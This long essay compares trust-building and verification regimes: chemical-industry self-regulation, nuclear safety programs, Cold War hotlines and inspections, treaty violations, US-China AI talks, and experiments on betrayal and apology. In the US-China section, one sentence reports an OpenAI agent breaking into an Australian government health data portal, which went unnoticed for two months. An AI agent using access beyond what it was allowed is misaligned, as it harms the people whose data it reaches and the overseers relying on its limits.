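In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers started a program called Responsible Care the next year, and the industry's main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency response. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. For years no outsider had to check these reports, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

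Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal data on toxic releases from American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They found that members reduced their releases more slowly than nonmembers, after allowing for differences such as size and line of business. King and Lenox attributed this to opportunism, since a company could enjoy the program's good name and leave the expensive work to others without being punished.

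Shared fate can't prevent this kind of free riding. Each chemical company wants its rivals to be careful, but it saves money by being less careful itself and bears only part of the resulting damage to the industry's reputation.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that plants owned by members of Responsible Care emitted about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by nonmembers. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, from the same year, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%. Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, while routine emissions rarely do. That explanation is a guess, and 69% is a suspiciously large effect for a program without sanctions. Still, Responsible Care is better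 evidence that unpoliced promises fail to control pollution than that they fail to prevent accidents. In 2005 the association began to require certification by outside auditors.

A trade association may also be the wrong body to set safety standards. The oil spill commission found that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbyist, increasingly proposed standards that almost any company could meet. The institute also opposed changes to a federal incident reporting rule that would have helped identify risks. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organization, so its staff can criticize a plant without weakening a case they are making to Congress.

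### Protection and punishment

| Program | Who receives reports | What protects reporters | Who can punish | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | NASA removes names, and the FAA waives some penalties | The FAA, on other evidence | Strong for airlines, weaker for the individuals who report |
| CAST and ASIAS | Joint bodies of industry and government | Limits on sharing and disclosure | The FAA, if a company breaks its rules | Strong |
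| INPO | INPO, which also inspects | Confidential reports and ratings | Fellow executives, the insurer and the NRC | Very strong |
| WANO | WANO and other operators | Confidential reviews | Mainly national regulators | Very strong, across borders |
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | The trade association | Companies assess themselves | The association, which rarely did | Strong for disasters, weak for routine pollution |

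Pilots wouldn't report to the FAA because it could punish them, yet utilities open their plants to INPO, whose ratings can raise their insurance premiums and humiliate their chief executives. The difference is probably that INPO's inspectors would find many of the problems anyway, so a plant manager gains little by hiding them. NASA has no inspectors in the cockpit. If a pilot misreads a clearance and nothing happens, often only the crew knows, so the FAA couldn't punish the error unless they reported it. A regulator therefore gives up the least by granting immunity when it would otherwise learn nothing.

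Anonymity may also help preserve airlines' shared interest in safety. If passengers could compare airlines by their near misses, a careful airline would gain customers whenever a careless one had a bad year, so it would have less reason to help its rival improve. Publishing the names would put more pressure on the careless airline, but it would also lead every airline to record less.

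## Can inspections and hotlines do the work of trust between hostile states?

Hostile states, like the operators in WANO, have no common authority over them to enforce what they agree to or are advised to do. They have relied on two kinds of substitute for trust. Hotlines and agreed signals make each side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Inspections make cheating less attractive because it is more likely to be caught.

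### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up a direct link, which opened on August 30. The link was an encrypted telegraph line, not a red telephone, as Chen (2026) notes in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*. Written messages gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think.

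Diplomats call a hotline a confidence-building measure, a limited step that makes a rival's conduct easier to read without limiting its main capabilities. The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel called a mistake. American carriers launched planes to help the ship, and President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline where they were going and why. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

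A government that was joining the war could have sent the same message. Johnson's message was easier to believe because Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet and could watch what the planes did next. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Either side could send threats over the line as quickly as reassurances, so it was most useful when neither wanted a fight.

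### Rules for warships

Soviet and American forces also came dangerously close to each other at sea. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American carrier in the Norwegian Sea. Captains on both sides harassed each other, and neither side could be sure when harassment would turn into an attack.

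The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two countries signed in Moscow in May 1972, set rules for these encounters. Ships had to stay clear of each other's formations. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at the ships' bridges. The navies also agreed on signals that crews could send by flag, light or radio without a shared language, for example to announce that a ship was about to launch aircraft or to ask another ship not to cross ahead of it.

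If a captain broke the rules, the other navy could complain through the naval attachés in Washington and Moscow. Officers from both navies met once a year to go through the incidents one by one, often with photographs. The meetings were private and mostly excluded diplomats, so an admiral could admit that one of his captains had behaved badly without embarrassing his government.

The US Navy counted more than 100 dangerous incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. These numbers are rough because the navies defined "dangerous" loosely. Better relations in the 1970s can't explain the whole decline, because by 1983 relations were terrible and the Soviet navy was operating farther from home than before. Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article, which seems fair.

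The agreement worked because neither navy gained much from collisions. The rules helped less when the governments seriously disagreed. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement covered only the high seas, and the two governments disputed which waters those were.

### How the INF inspections worked

Signals and hotlines would not have told the United States whether the Soviet Union was hiding missiles. The INF Treaty of 1987 therefore gave each side the right to send inspectors to the other's territory, in several stages:

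| Stage | What inspectors did |
|---|---|
| Baseline, July and August 1988 | Counted the missiles and launchers at sites on the lists that the two sides had exchanged |
| Elimination, to mid-1991 | Watched the other side burn, blow up, crush or launch its missiles |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a site had stopped all banned activity |
| Short-notice visits, to 2001 | Returned to listed sites, including closed ones, to check that no missiles had come back |
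| Factory monitoring, to 2001 | Lived beside one missile plant in each country and checked what left it |

Each country could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The hosts had little time to hide anything:

1. The inspecting country gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team of up to ten was coming, but did not name the site.
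2. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team named it.
3. Within an hour, the hosts had to stop moving anything out of the site that could be a banned missile or launcher.
4. Within nine hours, they had to get the team there.
5. The inspectors had 24 hours to look around, with a possible extension of eight. They could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.

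The factory monitoring dealt with a harder problem, because the Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and checked vehicles leaving the plant. They could have a missile canister opened up to eight times a year. Soviet inspectors did the same job at a plant in Magna, Utah.

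Inspections can deter cheating without finding everything. Suppose a government values a hidden batch of missiles at 4 and getting caught at −12. If *q* is its chance of getting caught, the expected value of cheating is 4(1 − *q*) − 12*q*, which is negative once *q* is above one in four. The inspectors could visit only listed sites and had no right to search elsewhere, but a government that wanted to hide missiles would have had to build, store and maintain them somewhere else without satellites or spies noticing. It could never have tested them openly or trained many crews on them.

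The American government at first demanded much wider access, including inspections of suspicious sites that were not on any list. In 1987, when the Soviet Union became willing to accept intrusive inspection, American officials had to consider letting Soviet inspectors into private factories and intelligence facilities, and they dropped the demand.

### Why arms control is rare

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal too much else. Two states that are arming against each other could save money by agreeing to arm less, but each would need to see enough of the other's forces to know that it was complying. Inspectors may also learn where to aim, how the defenses work or how weak the other side is. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals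 enough to catch cheating without endangering the state that allows it.

Suppose arms control is worth 5 units to a state, and inspections with a 25% chance of catching a cheat would reduce its security by 3 units. The state should accept. If cheating were easier to hide, inspectors would have to see much more to have the same chance of catching it. The loss of security might then rise to 8, and the state should refuse even if it had no intention of cheating. So a refusal isn't proof of bad faith, though a rival will probably take it that way.

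Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but still obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, partly because the security services that guarded its weapons secrets also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors investigating the weapons could learn how he was protected. He had good reason for his fear, because American intelligence used the inspections to spy, and American bombers struck his security services in December 1998.

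The Cold War evidence is more mixed. As the theory predicts, in the 1970s the superpowers limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count without inspectors entering the other country, and did not limit warheads or factories. But both governments also wanted to keep building better missiles, and a government that wants a weapon has a reason to say that inspection would be too dangerous. Historians can rarely tell whether that claim was an excuse or a real fear. The INF Treaty fits the theory fairly well, since a complete ban is easier to check than a limit (one missile is enough to prove a breach) and the secrets of a missile due for scrapping are worth less.

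Technical measures can also reduce the problem. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring the launchers outside, so that satellites could count them. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, scientists worked out how to measure a nuclear explosion without learning much about the bomb.

### From visits to inspectors in Argentina and Brazil

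In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were both under military rule, and each had a nuclear program that the other feared might lead to a bomb. By the 1980s both were working to enrich uranium at plants outside international inspection. In 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones.

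The presidents of Argentina and Brazil started with visits to each other's nuclear sites. In July 1987 Argentina's Raúl Alfonsín took Brazil's José Sarney to the uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had kept secret until 1983. That September, before telling the public, Sarney told Alfonsín that Brazil could enrich uranium too. In April 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment center at Iperó, and later that year Sarney visited an Argentine laboratory for separating plutonium.

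These visits were very poor verification, since a president on a tour can't measure how much uranium a plant has produced. They were more useful as signals of good faith, because each host showed his rival something he could have kept hidden and took a risk with his own armed forces by doing so. The technical staff who came along also met the people they would later have to inspect.

Argentina and Brazil began their rapprochement under military rule, so the timing only partly supports giving democracy the credit. Civilian government returned to Argentina in December 1983 and to Brazil in March 1985, but the military governments had already settled a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. In 1983, Argentina's last military president warned Brazil's before he announced the enrichment plant. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*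 (2015), in which Rodrigo Mallea, Matias Spektor and Nicholas Wheeler brought former officials from both countries together to compare memories, also traces the rapprochement to the generals.

Still, the generals never opened their enrichment plants to each other. Civilian presidents had a reason to do so that the generals lacked, because the rivalry gave the armed forces money and influence that the new governments wanted to reduce. But Brazil's navy kept control of its program, and formal inspection came only after Fernando Collor replaced Sarney in Brazil and Carlos Menem replaced Alfonsín in Argentina. Both new presidents wanted foreign trade and technology, which were easier to get without a suspicious nuclear program. Civilian rule probably made the visits possible, but the wish for trade probably did more to turn them into a formal inspection system.

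Argentina and Brazil also had an easier task than the superpowers, because neither had a bomb and neither expected the other to attack. Even so, they kept some secrets. Brazil covered parts of its centrifuges with panels, and in 2004 it quarreled with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also inspects both countries, over how much of the centrifuges the agency's staff could see.

### The United States and China

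AI would be much harder to inspect than an enrichment plant. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and the technology has spread widely through the economy. Both seem true of AI. An inspector checking what was being trained in a data center might have to look at everything else running there. So it is not surprising that the American and Chinese governments have begun with talks rather than inspections.

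Before September 2026, the United States and China had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Washington that September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l waterways* (2026). "SI" is short for super intelligence, Trump's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American text beside the Chinese government's, which is nearly identical but keeps the term "AI". The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November 2026 and the Chinese "in" November. Both wrote of a "next" exchange, presumably because officials had already discussed AI at trade talks earlier in September.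 China's commerce ministry called that discussion the first dialogue, according to Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear what would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. Some Chinese officials evidently saw the gap too. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November round settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that failed to report.

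There is little sign that this round took place. On November 10 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to compare methods of testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on November 19 and discussed AI. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump spoke of minimum guardrails but said the two had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the official Chinese account, which Yang and Wang (2026) reported in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xi called for more communication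 about AI risks, but the account mentions neither a dialogue round nor the channel. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round only as scheduled for November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. Officials may have met quietly, but the presidents' discussion was not the working meeting that the texts promised.

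Accounts conflict on whether the channel is operating. In the Chinese television report that Chen wrote up in early October, Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood that it had begun operating. Five weeks later Bessent, whose government would run one end of it, said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week after that, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Rudd may know something that officials have not announced, but it is safer to assume that little exists yet beyond the agreement. The hotline of 1963 opened ten weeks after the two governments signed the memorandum, which had specified the cable route and the equipment. The same amount of time has now passed since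 the Washington summit, and the public still doesn't know who would answer a Chinese or American warning.

A working hotline also needs someone willing to answer it. In August 2022 the Chinese government canceled several military talks with the United States, including regular maritime safety meetings, because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Soviet and American navies continued their yearly reviews through most of the Cold War's disputes, whereas Chinese leaders have tended to suspend contact when relations are bad. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a habit of talking before an emergency, which those reviews gave the two navies.

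Companies create a further problem that navies did not have, because a government can only pass on what its AI labs have told it. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, the company noticed only in August and told Australia on September 10, by Chen's account. A warning can also reveal what a model can do, so Coe and Vaynman's problem arises even without inspectors. A duty to report early, limited to incidents already affecting the other country, would reveal the least.

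### Does checking build trust or replace it?

Better inspection makes a clean record more likely but less informative about whether a rival government is trustworthy. If inspectors were certain to catch any cheating, trustworthy and untrustworthy governments would both comply. In Kydd's terms, a belief of 0.4 that the rival is trustworthy would stay at 0.4 even after years of clean inspections. If inspection were weaker, and half of untrustworthy governments cheated each year and were eventually discovered, a clean year would raise the belief to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57.

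Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found something similar in the laboratory experiments reported in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002). People whose partners cooperated under a binding contract tended to credit the contract, and trust dropped when the experimenters removed it. Nonbinding contracts made it easier for people to conclude that their partner was decent. The participants were strangers playing for small stakes, but governments could easily make the same inference, and they have more reason to, since they employ people to look for hidden motives.

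Wheeler and colleagues take the opposite view and see consent to inspection as an act of trust. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, because the evidence of good intentions is the choice to let inspectors in, not what they find. It also suggests why inspections did so little for trust in Iraq, where the government had no real choice, while the visits of 1987 and 1988 did a good deal for trust between Argentina and Brazil, whose presidents could have refused them.

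Under Keating and Ruzicka's test, states that trust each other drop their precautions. Argentina and Brazil still don't meet it, because they have kept ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, for more than 30 years. But ABACC also reassures other governments and reduces the work left to foreign inspectors, so its survival is weak evidence that the two countries still suspect each other. The end of INF inspections in 2001 doesn't show whether the United States and Russia trusted each other by then, because the treaty had set that date in advance.

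## What happens to trust after a treaty is broken?

In 2014, thirteen years after inspections under the INF Treaty ended, the American government publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and in 2019 the treaty collapsed. But a violation doesn't always end cooperation. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, then admitted it, tore the radar down and signed a major new arms treaty in 1991.

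A country can also lose a rival's trust by openly leaving an agreement, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal.

| | Soviet biological weapons | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile | Iran nuclear deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise** | No biological weapons (1972) | Early warning radars only at the country's edge, facing outward (1972) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (1987) | Iran limits its nuclear program, and other countries lift sanctions (2015) |
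| **What happened** | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program | The Soviet Union built a radar far inland | Russia tested and deployed such a missile, by the American account | The United States left and reimposed sanctions (2018) |
| **How others learned of it** | An anthrax outbreak and defectors | Satellites | Satellites and other intelligence | A presidential announcement |
| **Response** | Denial, then partial admission in 1992 | Denial, then full admission in 1989 | Denial and counter-accusations | The United States called the deal too weak |
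| **Result** | Visits stopped in 1994, and suspicion remains | Demolition and a new treaty | The treaty ended in 2019 | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |

### The Soviet biological weapons program

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and transfer of such weapons. It did not provide for inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes whose civilian drug and vaccine research hid work on weapons. Some of its scientists believed the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991.

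In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When American diplomats asked about the outbreak, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States, and several American scientists found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who later led the team that disproved it. The team mapped where the victims had been on a single day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

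Western governments learned the scale of the program from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, defected in October 1989, according to CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland. Alibek followed in 1992.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In April 1992 he banned illegal work on biological weapons, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the deaths. Russia also admitted the Soviet violation in a declaration under the convention, according to notes of a 1992 meeting (Meselson Archive, 2025). That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in a Trilateral Statement to visit each other's facilities. Russia said it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military programs. A senior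 American official welcomed the process but said, in a briefing kept by the Federation of American Scientists, "We clearly do not know the full state of affairs".

The visits soon stopped, and the process had ended by the late 1990s. In Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, a minister said that British and American experts had visited five non-military sites in Russia, most recently in January 1994. A minister who answered the same question in 1999 counted four sites and also listed no visit after January 1994. Russia never opened its military laboratories. Russian officials wanted equal access to American and British sites, including drug companies' plants, and said they found some of what they saw there suspicious.

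Yeltsin's admission therefore gave other governments strong evidence about the past but almost none about the present. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive program. Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukraine and called a formal meeting under the convention in 2022. According to HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia's Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine*, the State Department said the Russian delegation had handed out its conclusions before the United States and Ukraine began their presentations. The convention still has no inspectors who could settle either accusation. Dando and Whitby (2024) think two decades "have been wasted" because of this weakness.

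### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty restricted where each side could put early warning radars because a large radar deep inside a country can also guide interceptors against incoming missiles. In 1983 American satellites spotted such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

Soviet planners put the Krasnoyarsk radar inland to save money. Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert, explains their choice in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), relying on a book by two former Soviet officials. The radar had to watch for missiles from the northeast. Sites in the far north that the treaty allowed, such as Noril'sk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure. After much internal debate, the defense minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site and a cover story for it.

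Soviet officials knew that the Americans were right. A document in the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, shows that a Communist Party defense official acknowledged the violation in an internal memo in December 1986. In public, the Soviet government kept denying it and complained about American radars in Britain and Greenland.

The Soviet government gave way in stages. It let American visitors tour the radar site in 1987. Later it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. American negotiators refused to give anything in return for correcting a violation. At a treaty review in August 1988, they said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union leveled the radar. They also rejected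 Mikhail Gorbachev's subsequent proposal to turn it into an international space research center.

In September 1989 Gorbachev promised unconditionally to take the radar down. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids," openly violated the ABM Treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Workers began dismantling it in the spring of 1990. In July 1991 the two countries signed START, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The ABM Treaty survived until the United States withdrew in 2002.

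Asia Times credits this outcome to persistent American pressure. That pressure probably kept Gorbachev from settling for less than demolition, but for several years it produced only denials, until he wanted a treaty badly enough to give up the radar.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty let countries test missiles for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, even at the ranges it banned for ground-launched missiles. According to ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, a 2018 statement from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, Russia exploited this exception in two steps:

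1. It tested the 9M729, a ground-based missile, from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometers.
2. It tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers.

Each test looked legal by itself. Together they gave Russia a banned missile that it could fire from a truck.

American officials raised the matter with Russia more than 30 times from 2013 on. For years Russian officials said they didn't know which missile the Americans meant. After the United States published the missile's Russian name in late 2017, they acknowledged it but said its range was legal. They also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, mainly by putting missile defense launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles.

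In January 2019 the Russian military showed foreign officials and journalists the canister and launcher of its 9M729 missile. It gave the missile's range as 480 kilometers and said that, apart from intercontinental missiles, no surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had exceeded the treaty's limit. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, argued in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) that the United States should now say exactly where Russia was wrong. His argument was reasonable, because the date and distance of a single long flight would have been hard for Russia to rebut. But those details might also have shown Russia how the United States tracked its tests.

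The United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019, after six months' notice. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile, using a launcher from the same family as those in Romania. The test made the Russian accusation look less absurd, though it didn't prove it. Krepon thinks the American withdrawal let Russia spread the blame. He also suggests that Russia's generals had always wanted to recover the missiles Gorbachev gave up, though he calls this speculation.

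In 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the 9M729 missile at Ukraine 23 times since late August (*Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine*, The Moscow Times, 2025). If any of those missiles flew much farther than 500 kilometers, Russia's account of the missile's range was false. Confirmation would come too late to save the treaty, which ended in 2019.

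The dispute didn't end all nuclear cooperation. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, which limited long-range weapons. That treaty had its own inspections, so each side could check the other's compliance even if it didn't believe the other's claims about the 9M729.

### The American withdrawal from the Iran deal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to accept close inspection, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the level needed for a bomb, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted many of their sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, though in 2016 Iran twice held slightly too much heavy water, which some reactors use.

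Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018, and restored the sanctions. He complained that some limits would expire, that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and support for armed groups, and that Iran had lied about its past weapons research. Good evidence supported the last charge. But his own State Department had certified in 2017 that Iran was complying, so he was arguing that the deal was bad, not that Iran had broken it.

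The United States and Iran disagree about whether the withdrawal was lawful. The deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and American officials said a president was free to end it. Iran replied that the United States had violated the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal. The distinction between breach and withdrawal mattered little to Iran's leaders, who had given up most of their enriched uranium and then lost what they had received in exchange.

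Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve trade with it. They mostly failed because companies feared American penalties. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits on how much enriched uranium it could hold and how highly it could enrich it, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

When Joe Biden's administration tried to restore the nuclear deal, Iranian negotiators wanted a guarantee that the next president wouldn't leave again. Biden could not give one. He would have needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and a later president could probably have left even that. Iran also risked more than America did, since a president could restore sanctions with a signature, while Iran would have needed months to rebuild its stockpile. The talks stalled in 2022, though the missing guarantee was probably only part of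 the cause. Iran had other reasons to delay, including the nuclear progress it was making in the meantime. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

A country that openly withdraws from an agreement does not give the other side reason to suspect hidden violations, but it can still make its future promises less credible. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran's leaders learned that an American promise might last only until the next election, and no later president could disprove that by being honest.

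### Betrayal and bad luck

Economists and psychologists have tested how people react to betrayal and what helps them trust again. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) asked whether people mind being betrayed more than losing the same money by chance. They recruited 145 people around Boston. In the main versions of the experiment, one participant chose between a certain $10 each for themselves and a partner, and a gamble. If the gamble paid off, both got $15. If it didn't, the participant who chose it got $8 and the partner got $22.

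In one version the second person chose the outcome, and in the other the experimenters determined it by drawing a marble from an urn. They asked each first participant how likely the good outcome would have to be for them to take the risk. Someone who cared only about their own average winnings would accept any chance above 2/7, or about 29%, since 8 + 7 × 2/7 = 10. On average, participants required a 32% chance when the outcome depended on the marble and 54% when it depended on a person.

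These answers give a rough dollar estimate of how much participants disliked betrayal. Demanding a 54% chance makes sense if being betrayed is as bad as ending up with $4.13, because 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4.13 is 10. The same calculation for the marble gives $7.65. Assuming that participants otherwise cared only about average winnings, they considered betrayal about $3.50 worse than bad luck.

If governments feel the same way, they need more confidence in each other before they cooperate. In the assurance game described earlier, if betrayal also hurt Lab A's managers as much as losing 3 points, the threshold for cooperating would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

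In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, bringing the total to 833 people. In the combined sample from these countries and the United States, participants were more wary of people than of chance, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six countries. Later evidence is mixed. A brain-scanning study described in the review *Trust Games and Beyond* found that participants took the risk 63% of the time when a computer decided the outcome and 49% when a person did. Men accounted for most of that gap. But in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, Fetchenhauer and colleagues tested 841 people and found no sign of the effect. Their participants were more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery with the same perceived odds.

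One possible reason is that people feel rude showing distrust to a stranger. Intelligence officials don't worry about being rude to a rival government in this way. So betrayal aversion may still matter between rivals, but the laboratory evidence for it is too inconsistent to support strong conclusions.

### Apology or denial

The Soviet and Russian governments denied every accusation at first. Experiments suggest that this was less foolish than it looks.

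Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a video of a job interview with an accountant. The recruiter had heard that the accountant filed a wrong tax return in her last job. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized or denied it. In a second experiment with 444 students, a memo also revealed whether an investigation had found her guilty. Students rated her integrity from 1 to 7:

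| Accusation and finding | She apologized | She denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence, no finding | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Dishonesty, no finding | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Incompetence, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| Dishonesty, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Dishonesty, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 |

Apology repaired trust better than denial when the accusation was incompetence, but denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues attribute this to what people infer from a single act. A good worker can make a mistake, so one failure is weak evidence that she lacks skill. But people assume that only a dishonest person cheats, so admitting to one deliberate fraud convinces them that she is dishonest.

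The fourth row has the most awkward result for anyone who wants honest rivals. When the accountant had cheated, lying about it hardly affected how students rated her integrity. It did make them less willing to hire her, with an average score of 2.82 out of 7 after a false denial, compared with 4.07 after an apology.

Fuoli and colleagues report in *Denial outperforms apology* that later experiments have supported the main pattern. Their own study tested a company instead of a person, and denial again worked better than apology when the accusation was dishonesty. However, none of these students had lost anything themselves, so they were closer to neutral countries watching a treaty dispute than to the government that had kept the treaty. Meselson was in a similar position when he accepted the story about contaminated meat early on, as an outsider with no access to the evidence. American intelligence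 agencies were much harder to persuade.

### Lies and broken promises

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied people who had been cheated themselves. Each of their 262 participants, nearly all of them aged 19 to 22, started every round with $6. A participant could keep the money or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers had decided in advance that the partner would return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five.

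Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also received a note in which the partner falsely promised to return $12. Before round three, participants received a promise that the partner would always return $9, an apology, both, or neither.

Participants whose partner had been greedy but had not lied mostly recovered their trust within a few rounds. A promise sped up recovery, raising the share who passed their money in round three by 58 percentage points, though participants who received no promise had nearly caught up by round six. The apology made no significant difference. After a lie, the promise raised the round-three share by only about 7 points. Without a promise or an apology, deceived participants were still 36 points less likely to pass their money in round six than those whose partner had been greedy but had not lied.

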